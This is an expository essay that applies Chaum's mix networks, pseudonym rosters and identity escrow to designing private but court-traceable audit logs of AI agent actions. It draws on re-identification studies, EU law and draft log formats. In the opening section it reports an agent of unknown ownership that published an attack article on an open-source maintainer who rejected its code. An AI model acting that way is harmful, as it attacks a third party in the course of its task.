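# Chaum's mix networks and escrowed identity as a model for private logs of AI agent actions

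## The problem of logging AI agents without exposing their users

An AI agent is an AI system that acts on behalf of a person or organisation, called its principal, for example by paying a bill, sending a message or changing code. An agent log is a collection of records, each describing one action, that somebody can consult later to find out what happened. Because agents handle their principals' private and business affairs, their logs also contain information about the principals.

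Cryptographers faced a similar conflict between privacy and accountability in email. David Chaum's *Untraceable Electronic Mail, Return Addresses, and Digital Pseudonyms* (1981) described relay computers, called mixes, that hide who sent which message but can together identify the holder of a single pseudonym. In later designs, outside organisations hold the real name in escrow and release it only through legal process. Together, these ideas might serve as a template for agent logs that are private by default but attributable under a court order.

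### What an agent log contains and who wants it

*An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) is a detailed design that two engineers submitted as a draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force. The task force writes many of the internet's technical standards but has not endorsed this draft. The design has four types of record. An interaction record captures what passes between a person and an agent, such as a prompt or an approval. An action record captures what the agent did to an outside system, as observed at the point where the action took effect. A delegation record shows one agent handing part of its authority to another, and an authorisation transition record shows a change in what an agent may do.

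In the sample action record, agent-42, acting for user-123, creates an event in a calendar service at 10:00 on 14 May 2026, under a permission that expires an hour later. The record shares an identifier with the interaction record that led to it, so a reader can trace the action to the instruction behind it. Ordinary logs seldom allow this. For a payment, they typically record that it was executed but don't clearly link it to who approved it or what the user had asked for.

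Several parties want that chain. The principal may want a refund. In an example from the draft, a user asks for a cheap flight, the user's agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a business-class ticket that they cannot cancel. Without a log, the user cannot tell which of the three agents went wrong. An auditor wants to compare an agent's conduct with the user's instruction and the permissions in force at the time, without trusting the agent. According to PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026), a bank may see what a shopping agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. Google's Agent Payments Protocol partly addresses this by creating records that, according to Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), can show what information each participant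 received when a transaction ends in dispute.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging actions, handoffs between agents and intermediate outputs so that investigators can reconstruct a failure step by step. It also recommends giving every running copy of an agent its own lasting identifier, since otherwise nobody can tell the actions of identical copies apart.

A person harmed by an agent may have had no dealings with its principal. Early in 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python plotting library Matplotlib, rejected code that an agent had submitted, and the agent published an article attacking him. Shambaugh described it in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) as an agent "of unknown ownership", and no one had claimed responsibility when The Decoder published *Developer targeted by AI hit piece warns society cannot handle AI agents*.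 The operator later came forward, but a victim in this position has nobody to hold liable until the operator is known.

### What the records reveal

The detail that makes a log useful also exposes people. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) calls this a paradox and gives the example of a medical agent. The agent must be auditable because its errors could be catastrophic, but its audit trail may contain intimate facts about patients. Kühlewind and Birkholz admit that their own design has this problem. Prompts and replies often contain personal or confidential business information, and the identifier that lets an auditor follow one task across several services also makes it possible to follow the user.

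Even with names removed, an agent's logs can still reveal personal information about its users. In *How Much Can Tool Calls Reveal About You?*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what an observer can infer from an agent's tool calls, meaning its requests to outside services and the results that come back. They created 1,000 synthetic users with 17 attributes each, including citizenship and religious belief, and had an agent carry out a travel, a health, a shopping and a career task for every user. Language models acting as attackers then tried to infer the attributes from the tool calls, without seeing the conversations. The default attacker guessed 17.97% of the attributes correctly with no tool calls. Seeing the calls from one task raised this modestly, to 26.25%, and seeing the calls from all four tasks, linked to the same user, raised it to 32.77%. The attackers almost never recovered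 exact identifiers (35 correct predictions in 16,000).

Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, tested whether the recipient of a trace, the detailed record of one run, can work out which customer it concerns. They exported 240 runs of scripted data-processing workflows under 15 privacy policies and attacked the exports. One common form of redaction, which searches for patterns such as e-mail addresses and blanks them out, left enough encoded fragments for a matching program to identify the customer in 225 of the 240 runs. Some other policies defeated the matching program completely. But under every policy, an attacker who already knew how many rows of data each customer had could identify the right customer in 97 runs from the row count alone. The test favoured this attacker because only three of the 32 candidate customers had any rows. When the researchers removed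 the relevant counters from one of the exports, the attack stopped working.

This seems to contradict a result from Duan and colleagues, whose attackers did worse than guessing (14.53%) when they saw only the metadata and the order of the calls. The results probably differ because of what the attacker knows beforehand. A row count gives no hint of anyone's religion, but someone who has a list of customers and their row counts can use it much like a name to identify the customer.

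### Three policies for names

The simplest policy is to put a name on every record. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes this in a governance scheme for AI systems in companies, where each agent has a unique, persistent identifier that appears in every audit entry and a designated human owner who answers for it. In *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents*, He, Shan and colleagues (2026) report that leading vendors treat "no anonymous agents" as a baseline requirement. A harmed party with access to such a log can immediately identify whom to approach, but so can everyone else with access. He and colleagues argue that a person or small firm running an agent has a legitimate interest in not revealing its legal identity to every platform and trading partner, because platforms have repeatedly exploited such knowledge commercially.

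The opposite policy is to keep records that nobody can trace to a principal. If nobody holds the names, nobody can leak them or be compelled to hand them over. Xu and colleagues tested an export that reported whether the rows belonged to the customer who had asked for them, without identifying that customer. Using this export, their diagnostic program obtained correct output in all 210 faulty runs, and a second, independently written program did so in 39 of 42. An engineer can therefore often repair an agent's mistake without learning whom it affected. But He and colleagues object that someone who observes everything an unnamed agent does may still have nobody to sue for damages. They conclude that reputation systems and advance restrictions on what agents may do are not enough either, because damaging an agent's reputation does not compensate anyone and restrictions cannot prevent every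 harm.

Identity escrow is the compromise. Each record carries a pseudonym, and whoever checks the record never sees a name but is assured that an authorised party can recover it. The organisations that share this power are called escrow keepers, and recovering the identity behind a record or a pseudonym is called opening it. He et al., who helped to build a Chinese national system of this kind, defend the policy for actions with legal consequences. They argue that such cases require a reliable path from the action to the agent and from the agent to a definite legal principal, available only through due process. They acknowledge that the anonymity is conditional and that, in their system, it rests on trust in the state.

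It is unclear whether identity escrow, combined with the mixes Chaum designed for mail, would work for agents. The relays in a mix network cannot read the mail they pass on, and only the recipient needs to, whereas an agent's record exists so that an auditor or investigator can read it. An agent may also produce many records in a day, and the bank or airline it deals with keeps records of its own. These differences might make the model unworkable, or they might only require changes to it.

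### Keys, signatures and hashes

In public-key encryption, a user creates a matching pair of keys, publishes one and keeps the other secret. For example, a patient can use the public key on a clinic's website to encrypt a request to move an appointment to Tuesday, and only the clinic, which holds the private key, can decrypt it. Chaum writes K for the public key, K⁻¹ for the private key and K(X) for the encryption of a message X, so K⁻¹(K(X)) = X.

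Anyone can use the clinic's public key, so an eavesdropper who suspects what the patient wrote could encrypt the guess and compare the result with the message. To prevent this, Chaum has the patient attach a long string of random bits, R, before encrypting, which gives K(R, X). He calls this sealing. In his system, the mixes can also reveal the random strings to show who holds a particular pseudonym.

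A digital signature uses the keys the other way round. A landlord signs a notice with the private key, and any tenant can use the public key to check that it came from the landlord and nobody has altered it. In Chaum's notation the signed notice is Y = K⁻¹(C, X), where C is a large constant such as a row of zeros. Applying the public key K to Y brings back C and X, and the presence of C shows that the signature is genuine. Modern signature schemes work differently but give the same assurance.

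A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from data of any size. The same data always give the same hash, and nobody can feasibly construct different data to match it. An author might deposit the hash of a manuscript with a notary without showing the notary the text. If the author produces the manuscript years later, the notary can recompute the hash and check that it matches the one deposited. Kühlewind and Birkholz want agent logs to work this way, with a hash of the conversation in a shared log and the conversation itself stored somewhere more private. They note that the entry still reveals that an interaction took place at a certain time. Short and guessable content, such as the amount of a payment, also needs a random string added before hashing, for the same reason as in Chaum's sealing.

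### Anonymous, pseudonymous and linkable

*Privacy Considerations for Internet Protocols* (Cooper, Tschofenig et al., 2013) defines a person as anonymous when an observer cannot identify them within a set of other people, called the anonymity set. A pseudonymous person uses an assumed name that has no connection with their other names. Two items are unlinkable if an observer cannot tell, with enough confidence to be useful, whether they are related.

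For example, an unsigned note in the suggestion box of a thirty-person office is anonymous, and its anonymity set is the thirty people who could have written it. A note signed "Night Owl" is pseudonymous. Two notes signed "Night Owl" are linkable, and so are two unsigned notes in the same unusual green ink. Linked notes reduce the number of possible writers. If one shows that the writer works late and the other that the writer has a small child, perhaps only one person in the office fits both.

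In an agent log the pseudonym is a public key, and its holder proves control of it by signing. The longer a holder keeps the same key, the more records an observer can link. Xu and colleagues measured how well an attacker could recognise pairs of traces that shared a customer and input data, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When pseudonyms stayed the same across runs, the attacker scored 1.0000 in all three workflows. With a fresh pseudonym for each run, the scores were 0.8750, 0.5000 and 0.9633. Changing the pseudonym reduced the attacker to chance in one workflow but made little difference in another, presumably because other features of the traces still linked them.

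### A running example

Suppose the agents of 1,000 principals send their records to a common log. Each hour's encrypted records form a batch, which a mix processes and outputs together. The batch passes through a cascade, or fixed series, of three mixes, each run by a different independent body. Each mix removes one layer of encryption from every record and outputs the records in a new order. The final records carry pseudonyms instead of names.

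Recovering a name requires two of the three escrow keepers to cooperate. No keeper can do it alone, and if one loses a key, the other two can still answer a lawful request. But two keepers who conspire can recover any name they like.

In any given hour, each of the 1,000 principals has active agents with probability 1/10, independently of the others. Real agents would be busier at some times of day than at others, but this assumption simplifies the arithmetic. On average, 1,000 × 1/10 = 100 principals are active in an hour. The standard deviation is √(1,000 × 0.1 × 0.9), or about 9.5, so the number is between 80 and 120 in roughly 95% of hours. For an observer who knows whose agents were active but cannot trace records through the mixes, the anonymity set for any one record is therefore about 100 principals. For an observer who doesn't know whose agents were active, it is all 1,000.

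In the one disputed record, an agent bought goods for its principal and sent the $18,000 it owed to the wrong account. The seller has delivered the goods, has not been paid, and knows the buyer only by a pseudonym. If the principal had been the one to lose money, they could have come forward and proved with a signature that the pseudonym was theirs, and nobody else would need to reveal their identity. The seller cannot identify the buyer that way and has to ask a court for the name. The other 999 principals have an interest in the court's order revealing only that name.

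## How Chaum's 1981 mail system hides a sender and can name one

Encryption hides what a message contains, but anyone watching the network can still see who wrote to whom and when. Chaum called keeping these facts confidential the traffic analysis problem. An encrypted agent log has the same problem, because an observer could see which principal's computers submitted records at 10:04 and, for instance, match them with a payment that arrived at 10:05.

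Paul Baran of the RAND Corporation had proposed a solution for communication networks in 1964, but it required every user to trust a common authority. Chaum divided that trust among the operators of several mixes, so an attacker would have to corrupt all of them to trace a message. He wrote that, ideally, every participant would be one of these operators.

### Two assumptions

Chaum assumed that nobody can match sealed items with their unsealed contents, or forge an item, "without the appropriate random string or private key". He also assumed that anyone can learn the origin, destination and encrypted form of every message, and can add, remove or alter messages. The mixes therefore have to protect a sender even from someone who watches the whole network.

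The assumption about sealing was too optimistic for some early systems. Chaum, Das and colleagues (2016) acknowledge in *cMix*, a later mix design, that early mixing protocols relied on heuristic security arguments and that researchers have since found weaknesses in them.

### A single mix

To send a message M to a recipient at address A, the sender seals M with the recipient's public key, Kₐ, adds the address, and seals the result with the mix's public key, K₁. Each sealing includes a fresh random string, R₀ for the recipient and R₁ for the mix. The mix then performs this step:

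K₁(R₁, Kₐ(R₀, M), A) → Kₐ(R₀, M), A

It decrypts the item on the left with its private key, throws away R₁ and outputs the rest, which goes to the recipient at A.

If the sender left out R₁, an eavesdropper could identify them by encrypting an outgoing item with the mix's public key and finding a match among the incoming items. Anyone who learns R₁ can still do this test, and Chaum's method for naming the holder of a pseudonym depends on it.

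All items must be the same size, or an eavesdropper could follow the only large one through the mix. The mix collects a full batch, then outputs the items in lexicographic order, which is alphabetical order applied to strings of bits. An item's place in the output therefore depends on the items' bits, not on when it arrived.

Chaum has senders encrypt a long message and split it into several items. The number of items might then identify a sender, since an agent that rewrites a program could produce forty items in an hour, while an agent that pays a bill could produce only one. To prevent this, Chaum has every participant submit the same number of items to each batch, adding dummy items to reach that number.

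In the running example, suppose about 100 of the 1,000 principals each have one record to send in a given hour. If each of the others sends a dummy, even an observer who watches every connection cannot tell which principals were active. The anonymity set grows from about 100 to 1,000, but the mixes have to process ten times as many items. To reduce this load, each participant can instead send a random number of dummies, though Chaum concedes that this may allow some kinds of statistical attack.

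A mix must also process each item only once. Otherwise, an eavesdropper could copy a buyer's sealed item on its way to the mix and submit the copy in the same batch. The eavesdropper cannot read either copy, but both decrypt to the same thing, so the item that appears twice in the output must be the buyer's. Submitting the copy in a later batch also works, because the buyer's item then appears in the output of both batches.

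To stop this, the mix deletes duplicates within a batch and keeps a list of earlier items to catch later copies. It can discard the list when it changes its public key, and it needs no list if each random string contains a time stamp valid for only one batch. In the first version of the paper, a Berkeley memorandum of February 1979, Chaum guarded against the reuse of return addresses but not against repeats of ordinary mail.

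### A cascade of mixes

The operator of a single mix can link every sender to every item. Chaum therefore puts several mixes in a cascade and has the sender seal each item once for every mix. With three mixes, the item looks like this:

K₃(R₃, K₂(R₂, K₁(R₁, Kₐ(R₀, M), A)))

Chaum numbers the layers from the inside out, so the item goes first to the mix that can remove K₃ and last to the mix that can remove K₁.

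For an agent log, the closest match in the paper is the ballot that Chaum designed for elections:

K₃(R₃, K₂(R₂, K₁(R₁, K, K⁻¹(C, V))))

Here K, without a number, is the voter's pseudonym, V is the vote, and K⁻¹(C, V) is the signed vote. In an agent log, V would be the record. The cascade outputs the pair K, K⁻¹(C, V). Anyone can read it and check the signature.

Suppose a university runs the first mix, an auditing firm runs the middle one and a consumer group runs the last. The record of the misdirected $18,000 is one of 100 in its batch, each from a different principal, with no dummies.

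| Operator | What the mix receives | What the mix outputs | What the operator can tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| University | K₃(R₃, K₂(R₂, K₁(R₁, K, K⁻¹(C, V)))) | K₂(R₂, K₁(R₁, K, K⁻¹(C, V))) | The buyer submitted an item |
| Auditing firm | K₂(R₂, K₁(R₁, K, K⁻¹(C, V))) | K₁(R₁, K, K⁻¹(C, V)) | 100 items came from the university |
| Consumer group | K₁(R₁, K, K⁻¹(C, V)) | K, K⁻¹(C, V) | An agent of the principal with pseudonym K sent $18,000 to a certain account |

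If the university and the consumer group conspire, they have lists of the 100 senders and the 100 records, but only the auditing firm can match the items it received to the items it sent out, so to them the buyer could still be any of the 100. If the auditing firm conspires with the consumer group instead, they can trace the record back to one item in the university's output, but not to the computer that submitted it. One honest operator is enough to protect the buyer, whichever mix it runs. Chaum and colleagues kept this property in cMix, which also uses a fixed cascade.

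The ballot form lets the consumer group, and everyone else with access to the log, read the whole record, whereas with ordinary mail the group would see only an address and a sealed message. If only an auditor should read the records, the principals could use the mail form and address them to the auditor. Mixing does not remove identifying details from the record itself in either form, so if V includes the buyer's delivery address, three honest mixes cannot hide the buyer from anyone who reads the record.

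### Receipts for lost items

A mix might drop an item, by accident or on purpose. Chaum lets the sender ask for a signed receipt, which for a single mix has the form

Y = K₁⁻¹(C, K₁(R₁, X))

where X is the item that the mix should output. To complain, the sender produces Y, X and R₁. Anyone can then apply the mix's public key to Y to recover C and the sealed item, and check that sealing X with R₁ gives the same result. This proves that the mix accepted the item. The mix also signs each output batch as a whole, so a copy of the batch can prove that X is missing.

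In a cascade, the sender needs a receipt only from the first mix. If the auditing firm's mix never received the item, the firm can prove it with the batch that the university's mix signed.

Only the wronged sender can make such a complaint. That suits mail, because senders usually want their letters to arrive. But the buyer in the example might be glad if the record of the $18,000 disappeared. The seller could not prove that a mix had dropped it, because the seller has neither the receipt nor the random string. And if the buyer's agent never submitted a record, there would be no receipt, so Chaum's receipts cannot show that a log is complete.

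### Replies to an anonymous sender

Chaum also wanted recipients to be able to answer people whose names they did not know. A sender, x, can enclose an untraceable return address, K₁(R₁, Aₓ), Kₓ, in a message. Aₓ is the sender's real address, sealed so that only the mix can read it, and Kₓ is a public key made for the occasion. The recipient seals a reply with Kₓ and gives it to the mix together with the sealed address:

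K₁(R₁, Aₓ), Kₓ(R₀, M) → Aₓ, R₁(Kₓ(R₀, M))

The mix finds R₁ next to the address and uses it as a key to encrypt the reply again, so an eavesdropper cannot recognise the reply when it leaves. Only x can decrypt it, because x created both R₁ and Kₓ. In a cascade, every mix adds such a layer. Each return address works only once, for the same reason that a mix rejects repeated mail, so x must supply a new one for every reply. A sender can also enclose a return address to get certified mail, where the last mix returns a signed receipt showing that the letter came through intact.

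If the buyer's record included a return address, the seller could use it to ask for the $18,000 before going to court. A buyer whose agent had made an honest mistake could then pay without giving a name. But the seller could also try to trace the return address. Danezis and Clulow point out in *Compulsion Resistant Anonymous Communications* that someone who holds a return address can do this without intercepting any mail. They only have to make each mix on the route decrypt its layer, and the last one will reveal the real address.

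### The roster of pseudonyms

Chaum's system issues pseudonyms through a roster, a public list compiled by an authority that decides whom to accept but cannot tell which pseudonym belongs to whom. Each application contains whatever information the authority requires, along with a sealed letter containing the applicant's proposed pseudonym, K. For three mixes the letter is

K₃(R₃, K₂(R₂, K₁(R₁, K)))

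The authority cannot open the letter. It collects the letters from the applications it has accepted and sends them as one batch through a special cascade. The last mix outputs the pseudonyms in sorted order and signs the list, which becomes the roster.

In the running example, the authority would have 1,000 applications and 1,000 pseudonyms but could not match them. This protection depends on processing many letters together. If a new principal joined in March and the authority sent that letter through the cascade alone, everyone could see whose pseudonym came out.

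In an election, the authority admits only registered voters to the roster of pseudonyms. Anyone can then count the ballots, including only those whose pseudonym is on the roster and verifies the signature. Readers of an agent log could use the same check to confirm that each record came from a registered principal's agent, without learning which principal.

Chaum suggests that an organisation could also know its clients only by their pseudonyms on a roster. If people have to identify themselves when they apply, the organisation can be sure that nobody has two pseudonyms, so a buyer who failed to pay could not come back under a new one.

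### Naming the holder of one pseudonym

One sentence near the end of the section on pseudonyms describes how to undo this anonymity. "Under special circumstances, such as default of payment," Chaum writes, the mixes could show that a particular pseudonym corresponds to a particular application without revealing any other correspondence. Each mix in turn would supply the appropriate random string. The sentence is not in the 1979 memorandum, so Chaum must have added it later.

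The unpaid seller in the running example is in much the position Chaum had in mind. The seller knows the buyer's pseudonym, K, from the record. Suppose the university, the auditing firm and the consumer group also ran the cascade that produced the roster. The consumer group first supplies R₁, the string its mix found next to K. Anyone can then compute K₁(R₁, K) and find the result in the batch that the auditing firm's mix signed. The auditing firm supplies R₂, which lets anyone find the matching item in the university's batch the same way. The university then supplies R₃. Sealing that item with K₃ and R₃ reproduces the letter that came with one of the 1,000 applications, and the authority can look up the name on that application.

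The mix operators cannot use this procedure to frame someone else. A sealed item decrypts to only one result, so no choice of strings can turn K into another applicant's letter. The seller, the court and the buyer can all repeat the computation instead of trusting the operators.

The other 999 principals lose very little anonymity, because the strings for their letters remain secret. An observer trying to identify one of them has 999 candidates instead of 1,000. The last principal would be exposed automatically only if the mixes had identified the other 999.

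Once the seller knows who holds K, that knowledge identifies the buyer in every record signed with K, not just the disputed payment. Chaum's promise that no other correspondence comes to light applies to other people's pseudonyms. The buyer's agents are active in one hour out of ten, or 876 hours a year. If they produce one record per active hour and the buyer uses the same pseudonym all year, a dispute about one record would expose all 876.

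A fresh pseudonym for each record would avoid this, but the roster would then need about 876,000 entries a year for the 1,000 principals. The roster would also have to hide which 876 pseudonyms belong to the same principal.

### What the mixes need to keep

All three operators have to cooperate to trace an application. If the consumer group and the auditing firm supply their strings but the university refuses, the trail ends at one item in the university's output, and any of the 1,000 applications could have produced it. Requiring all three strings protects the buyer from two corrupt operators, but it also lets one stubborn or bankrupt operator block a lawful request. The two-of-three rule for escrow keepers in the running example avoids this deadlock but gives up the protection against two corrupt operators.

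The random strings, or the means of recovering them, must also still exist when somebody asks for them. A mix normally throws each string away. It can recover the string if it still has the sealed item and its old private key, and Danezis and Clulow assume that an attacker can force a mix to decrypt an item this way. If a mix has destroyed both the strings and the key, even a willing operator cannot help. The applicant chose the strings and may have kept them, but a buyer who is avoiding a debt is unlikely to volunteer them.

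More recent designs have the same requirement. *Traceable mixnets* (Agrawal, Nakarmi and colleagues, 2023) describes mixes that can answer limited questions about a batch. For example, they can prove that a disputed vote came from a particular polling booth without revealing who cast it. To answer later questions, the mixes must store the secret orders in which they rearranged the items, and anyone who steals these records can use them to link past items to their senders.

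For an agent log, the operators would have to decide how long to keep such material. If the mixes destroy their keys after one year and the seller needs two years to obtain a court order, the keys will be gone by the time the order arrives. If the mixes keep the keys for ten years, a burglar or a new government has ten years to obtain them.

Finally, the application must contain a name. Chaum allows people to apply for pseudonyms anonymously, and tracing such a pseudonym leads only to an anonymous application. He also allows an applicant to sign with an older pseudonym from a roster whose authority requires identification. To find that person, the mixes would have to trace the new pseudonym to the application, and the older roster's mixes would have to trace the older pseudonym. Even then, the random strings prove only which application a pseudonym came from, so the reliability of the name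 depends on how carefully the authority checked it.

### Who may order a disclosure

Chaum's paper mentions no court, warrant or escrow authority. It gives default of payment as an example of special circumstances but doesn't specify who decides whether a case qualifies, what evidence they need or whether the person concerned can object. In practice, the mix operators would decide together.

Operators might too readily volunteer tracing information to someone who pressures them. *Deterring Voluntary Trace Disclosure in Re-encryption Mix Networks*, by Golle, Wang and colleagues, proposes a design in which an operator who reveals a complete trace also automatically reveals a valuable secret key. This penalty would discourage improper disclosures, but it would also discourage an operator from obeying a court.

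Honest operators might also be forced to reveal an identity, for example by a court order. Danezis and Clulow observe that the traditional model of an attacker on an anonymity system includes eavesdroppers and corrupt operators but leaves out someone who compels an honest operator. The decryption works the same whether a judge or a blackmailer compels it. The mixes can also trace from a name to records. Starting from a named person's application, they can decrypt the sealed letter layer by layer and find that person's pseudonym, and with it all of their records. The cascade doesn't limit disclosure to tracing a disputed record to a name, so law or additional technology would have to enforce that limit.

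### Chaum's later answers to abuse

Chaum's 1981 system makes pseudonyms untraceable through mixing alone. It doesn't use blind signatures, which let an organisation sign something without seeing it. Chaum's *Blind Signatures for Untraceable Payments* appeared two years later, in 1983. Many people associate his pseudonyms with blind signatures, probably because his *Security without Identification* (1985) uses them to let people prove facts about themselves under different pseudonyms.

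Nobody can identify the holder of a 1985 pseudonym against the holder's will. Even if all the organisations conspired and tapped every communication line, they would not have enough information to link the pseudonyms. Chaum's answer to abuse is to withhold credentials. A clearinghouse might regularly certify that a person has committed no serious abuse, and organisations could refuse to deal with anyone who lacked a certificate. The buyer who owed $18,000 might be refused credit everywhere else, but the seller would still not know whom to sue.

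Chaum returned to the 1981 approach with PrivaTegrity, a messaging system that Wired (2016) described before its release. Nine administrators in nine countries would be able to trace a user only if all nine cooperated. Critics called this a backdoor. The computer scientist Bryan Ford replied in *Backdoors, Trusted Servers, and Deanonymization* (2016) that the property was "by no means new", because practically every anonymity system depends on some group of operators not conspiring.

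This time Chaum discussed when the operators should act. He considered reserving disclosure for serious abuse, limiting it to perhaps 100 cases a year, or forbidding the operators to disclose anything voluntarily, but he didn't endorse any. The prototype's nine servers would all run in Amazon's cloud, within reach of American subpoenas, although Chaum planned to move all but one abroad for the final version.

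## Deciding what each log record contains

In Chaum's ballot, V stands for whatever the voter submits, which can be a single word, but an agent's action has no natural size. A sample essay in ComplexDiscovery's *When the agent becomes a witness* (2026), a tutorial on using agent logs as evidence, describes an agent that retrieves 400 passages, discards 380, calls three tools and retries one of them before it answers. The log will contain almost none of this unless somebody decided in advance to record it. Designers also choose whether to keep the text of a prompt or only its hash, and whether to log every request or one in 100. A one-in-100 sample may be enough for an engineer looking for slow responses, but it would probably miss a single event such as the $18,000 payment.

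The designer of a private log also has to avoid recording so much that readers can identify the principal.

### What European law requires

Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The log must cover events that help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system once it is in use. For remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, the article lists minimum contents: the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match, and the staff who verified the result. The article does not require a log to name the person an agent acted for, so a pseudonymous log could apparently comply.

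Article 19, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, requires the provider of a high-risk system to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law, particularly data protection law, sets a different period. Article 26(6) places a similar duty on organisations that use such a system. A seller who needed eight months to obtain a court order might therefore find that the record had been lawfully deleted.

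These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with uses on the Act's high-risk list, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products. A type of system already on the market by then stays exempt until its design changes significantly. An agent that only orders goods would probably not count as high-risk, so its operator would keep a log by choice or because a bank or insurer insisted.

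The Act does not prescribe a format. ISO/IEC 24970, an international standard for AI system logging, entered its final draft ballot on 28 August 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery.

### A draft format for agent records

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with 12 mandatory and 15 optional fields. Like Kühlewind and Birkholz's design, it is an individual submission to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which has not endorsed it. The draft's account of the law is unreliable because it still gives August 2026 as the starting date and presents the list for biometric systems as applying to every high-risk system. But its fields are a useful inventory of what an agent record can hold.

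| Mandatory fields | What they hold | What they can reveal about the principal |
|---|---|---|
| Record and session identifiers | Random numbers for the record and for the run of work it belongs to | Which records belong to the same task |
| Timestamp | The time of the event, preferably to the millisecond | A match with the records of a bank or shop |
| Agent identifier and version | A lasting address for the agent, and its software version | Often the principal's name |
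| Action type and detail | One of seven types, such as a tool call or a delegation, with details that depend on the type | Which services the principal uses |
| Outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated | Little |
| Trust level | How thoroughly others have verified the agent's identity | Little |
| Record phase | Whether the record dates from before, during or after the action | Little |
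| Identifier and hash of the previous record | Links in a chain that exposes tampering | The order of the principal's actions |

The optional fields include the model used, the estimated cost, the country whose law applies and any human intervention. Sharif forbids raw inputs and outputs. The record of a tool call contains the tool's name and a hash of its parameters, and anyone who needs the originals for debugging must keep them in a separate system. Google, by contrast, advises developers to log inputs, tool parameters, outputs and, where feasible, the agent's intermediate reasoning, and then to secure the log separately because it contains so much.

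In Sharif's worked example, an agent transfers £500 and leaves six records in 1.21 seconds: the start of the session, a sanctions check, the result of the check, the decision to approve the payment, the payment and the end of the session. A reader of the log cannot see who received the money, but the agent's identifier includes the company's domain name, and the approval record gives the amount in plain figures. This suits a company's own auditors. In a log that many principals share, the domain name would expose the payer, so the designer would have to replace the identifier with a pseudonym and obscure the amount.

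For high-risk systems, Sharif requires one record before any payment, to document the authorisation, and another afterwards. In the case of the $18,000, the two records could help show whether the agent had approval to pay that account or switched accounts after getting approval. The outcome field would be less helpful. If the bank processed the transfer without an error, the agent would probably log a success, because the payment went through as the agent instructed. The mistake is visible only when the account on the invoice is compared with the account paid, so the record has to allow that comparison.

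### From one record per session to one per message

He and colleagues describe a range of choices about which actions leave a trace of the agent's identity. At one end, no actions do, and further along the range an agent can identify itself once per session, once for each call to an outside service, or in every message it sends during a session.

Suppose the buyer's agent connected to a payment service at 10:02, made three payments and disconnected at 10:06. A session record would show that an agent with the buyer's pseudonym was connected at that time. A record of each call would also link that agent to the $18,000. Even the call records might not settle who was at fault, since the seller's own agent could have supplied the wrong account number. To find out, an investigator would need the messages in which the two agents agreed the terms.

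Logging in more detail produces more linked records. If a busier agent made ten calls in each of the buyer's 876 active hours a year and exchanged five messages per call, it would leave 876 records at the session level, 8,760 at the call level and 43,800 at the message level. The message-level records would include all the haggling as well as the purchases.

In the Chinese system that He and colleagues helped to build, an agent generates a new proof for each call, but only when the service requires accountability. The proof shows that the agent is bound to a verified principal without naming the principal. The agent's identifier stays the same, so a service can link all the calls that one agent makes to it. Checking every call also lets the authorities cut off a misbehaving agent quickly, because its next call fails once they revoke its credential. An agent that had to identify itself only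 at the start of a session could carry on until the session ended.

More detailed records do not always identify the agent more precisely. In the Chinese system, an agent can create sub-agents that use its key, and their signed actions look exactly like its own. An investigator could trace a bad payment to the group sharing the key but not to the member that made it.

A log could use different levels for different actions. Sharif's rule for high-risk systems, which requires a record to be made before any action that changes something outside the agent, suggests one boundary. The log would then include the purchase of an oven but not the hour the agent spent comparing ovens. But an agent can do harm just by reading. If it looked through a patient's file without permission, it would change nothing outside itself, so the log would not record it.

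### How long a pseudonym should last

Computer security teams faced a similar choice long before AI agents. An intrusion detection system looks for signs of an attack, such as one account opening hundreds of files at night, so it has to collect records of what ordinary employees do. In 1997, Michael Sobirey, Simone Fischer-Hübner and Kai Rannenberg proposed replacing the employees' names in these records with pseudonyms.

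Their paper on pseudonymous audit described a system called AID. *PEEPLL* (Zimmer, Burkert and colleagues, 2020) explains that AID created pseudonyms by deterministic encryption, which always encrypts the same name to the same result. Chaum's sealing adds a random string to stop anyone from recognising a repeated message. AID needed repeated names to be recognisable, because monitoring programs in different parts of a network had to give one person the same pseudonym before an analyst could connect the programs' reports. Whoever held the decryption key could still recover a name. A private agent log has the same basic arrangement, with an analyst who works on pseudonyms and a key holder who can undo them.

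Zimmer and colleagues point out that the 1997 paper did not discuss limits on linking. If a pseudonym never changes, the profile attached to it grows more accurate, and the person behind it becomes easier to identify. In 2006, AOL published three months of search queries after replacing users' names with numbers. New York Times reporters identified searcher 4417749 from her queries.

PEEPLL, the system that Zimmer and colleagues built, puts a time limit on each pseudonym. A program beside each source of data, called a depositor, takes an identifier Q, such as a user name, and computes

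T = Mac(k, Q)

where Mac is a keyed hash, which nobody can compute without the secret key k. All the depositors share k. The depositor sends T to a separate vault, which looks it up in a table. If T is there, the vault returns the pseudonym it issued before. If not, it makes up a random pseudonym and adds it to the table. The depositor then puts the pseudonym in the record in place of Q. The vault never sees the user's name.

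At the start of each new period, i, the depositors derive a new key, tᵢ, from k and compute Mac(tᵢ, Q) instead. The vault also deletes its table. Either step alone prevents the vault from reusing an old pseudonym, so the limit holds as long as one side follows the rules. PEEPLL can also give each pseudonym a budget of uses and replace the pseudonym when the budget runs out. Some uses can count for more than others, so an agent's booking at a cancer clinic might use up as much of the budget as fifty grocery orders.

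Zimmer and colleagues left PEEPLL's procedure for identifying someone to future work, and the vault deletes the table that would make it possible. If the seller's court order arrived in the next period, nobody could use the vault to trace the old pseudonym. An agent log therefore needs a way to recover the name even after the links between records are gone.

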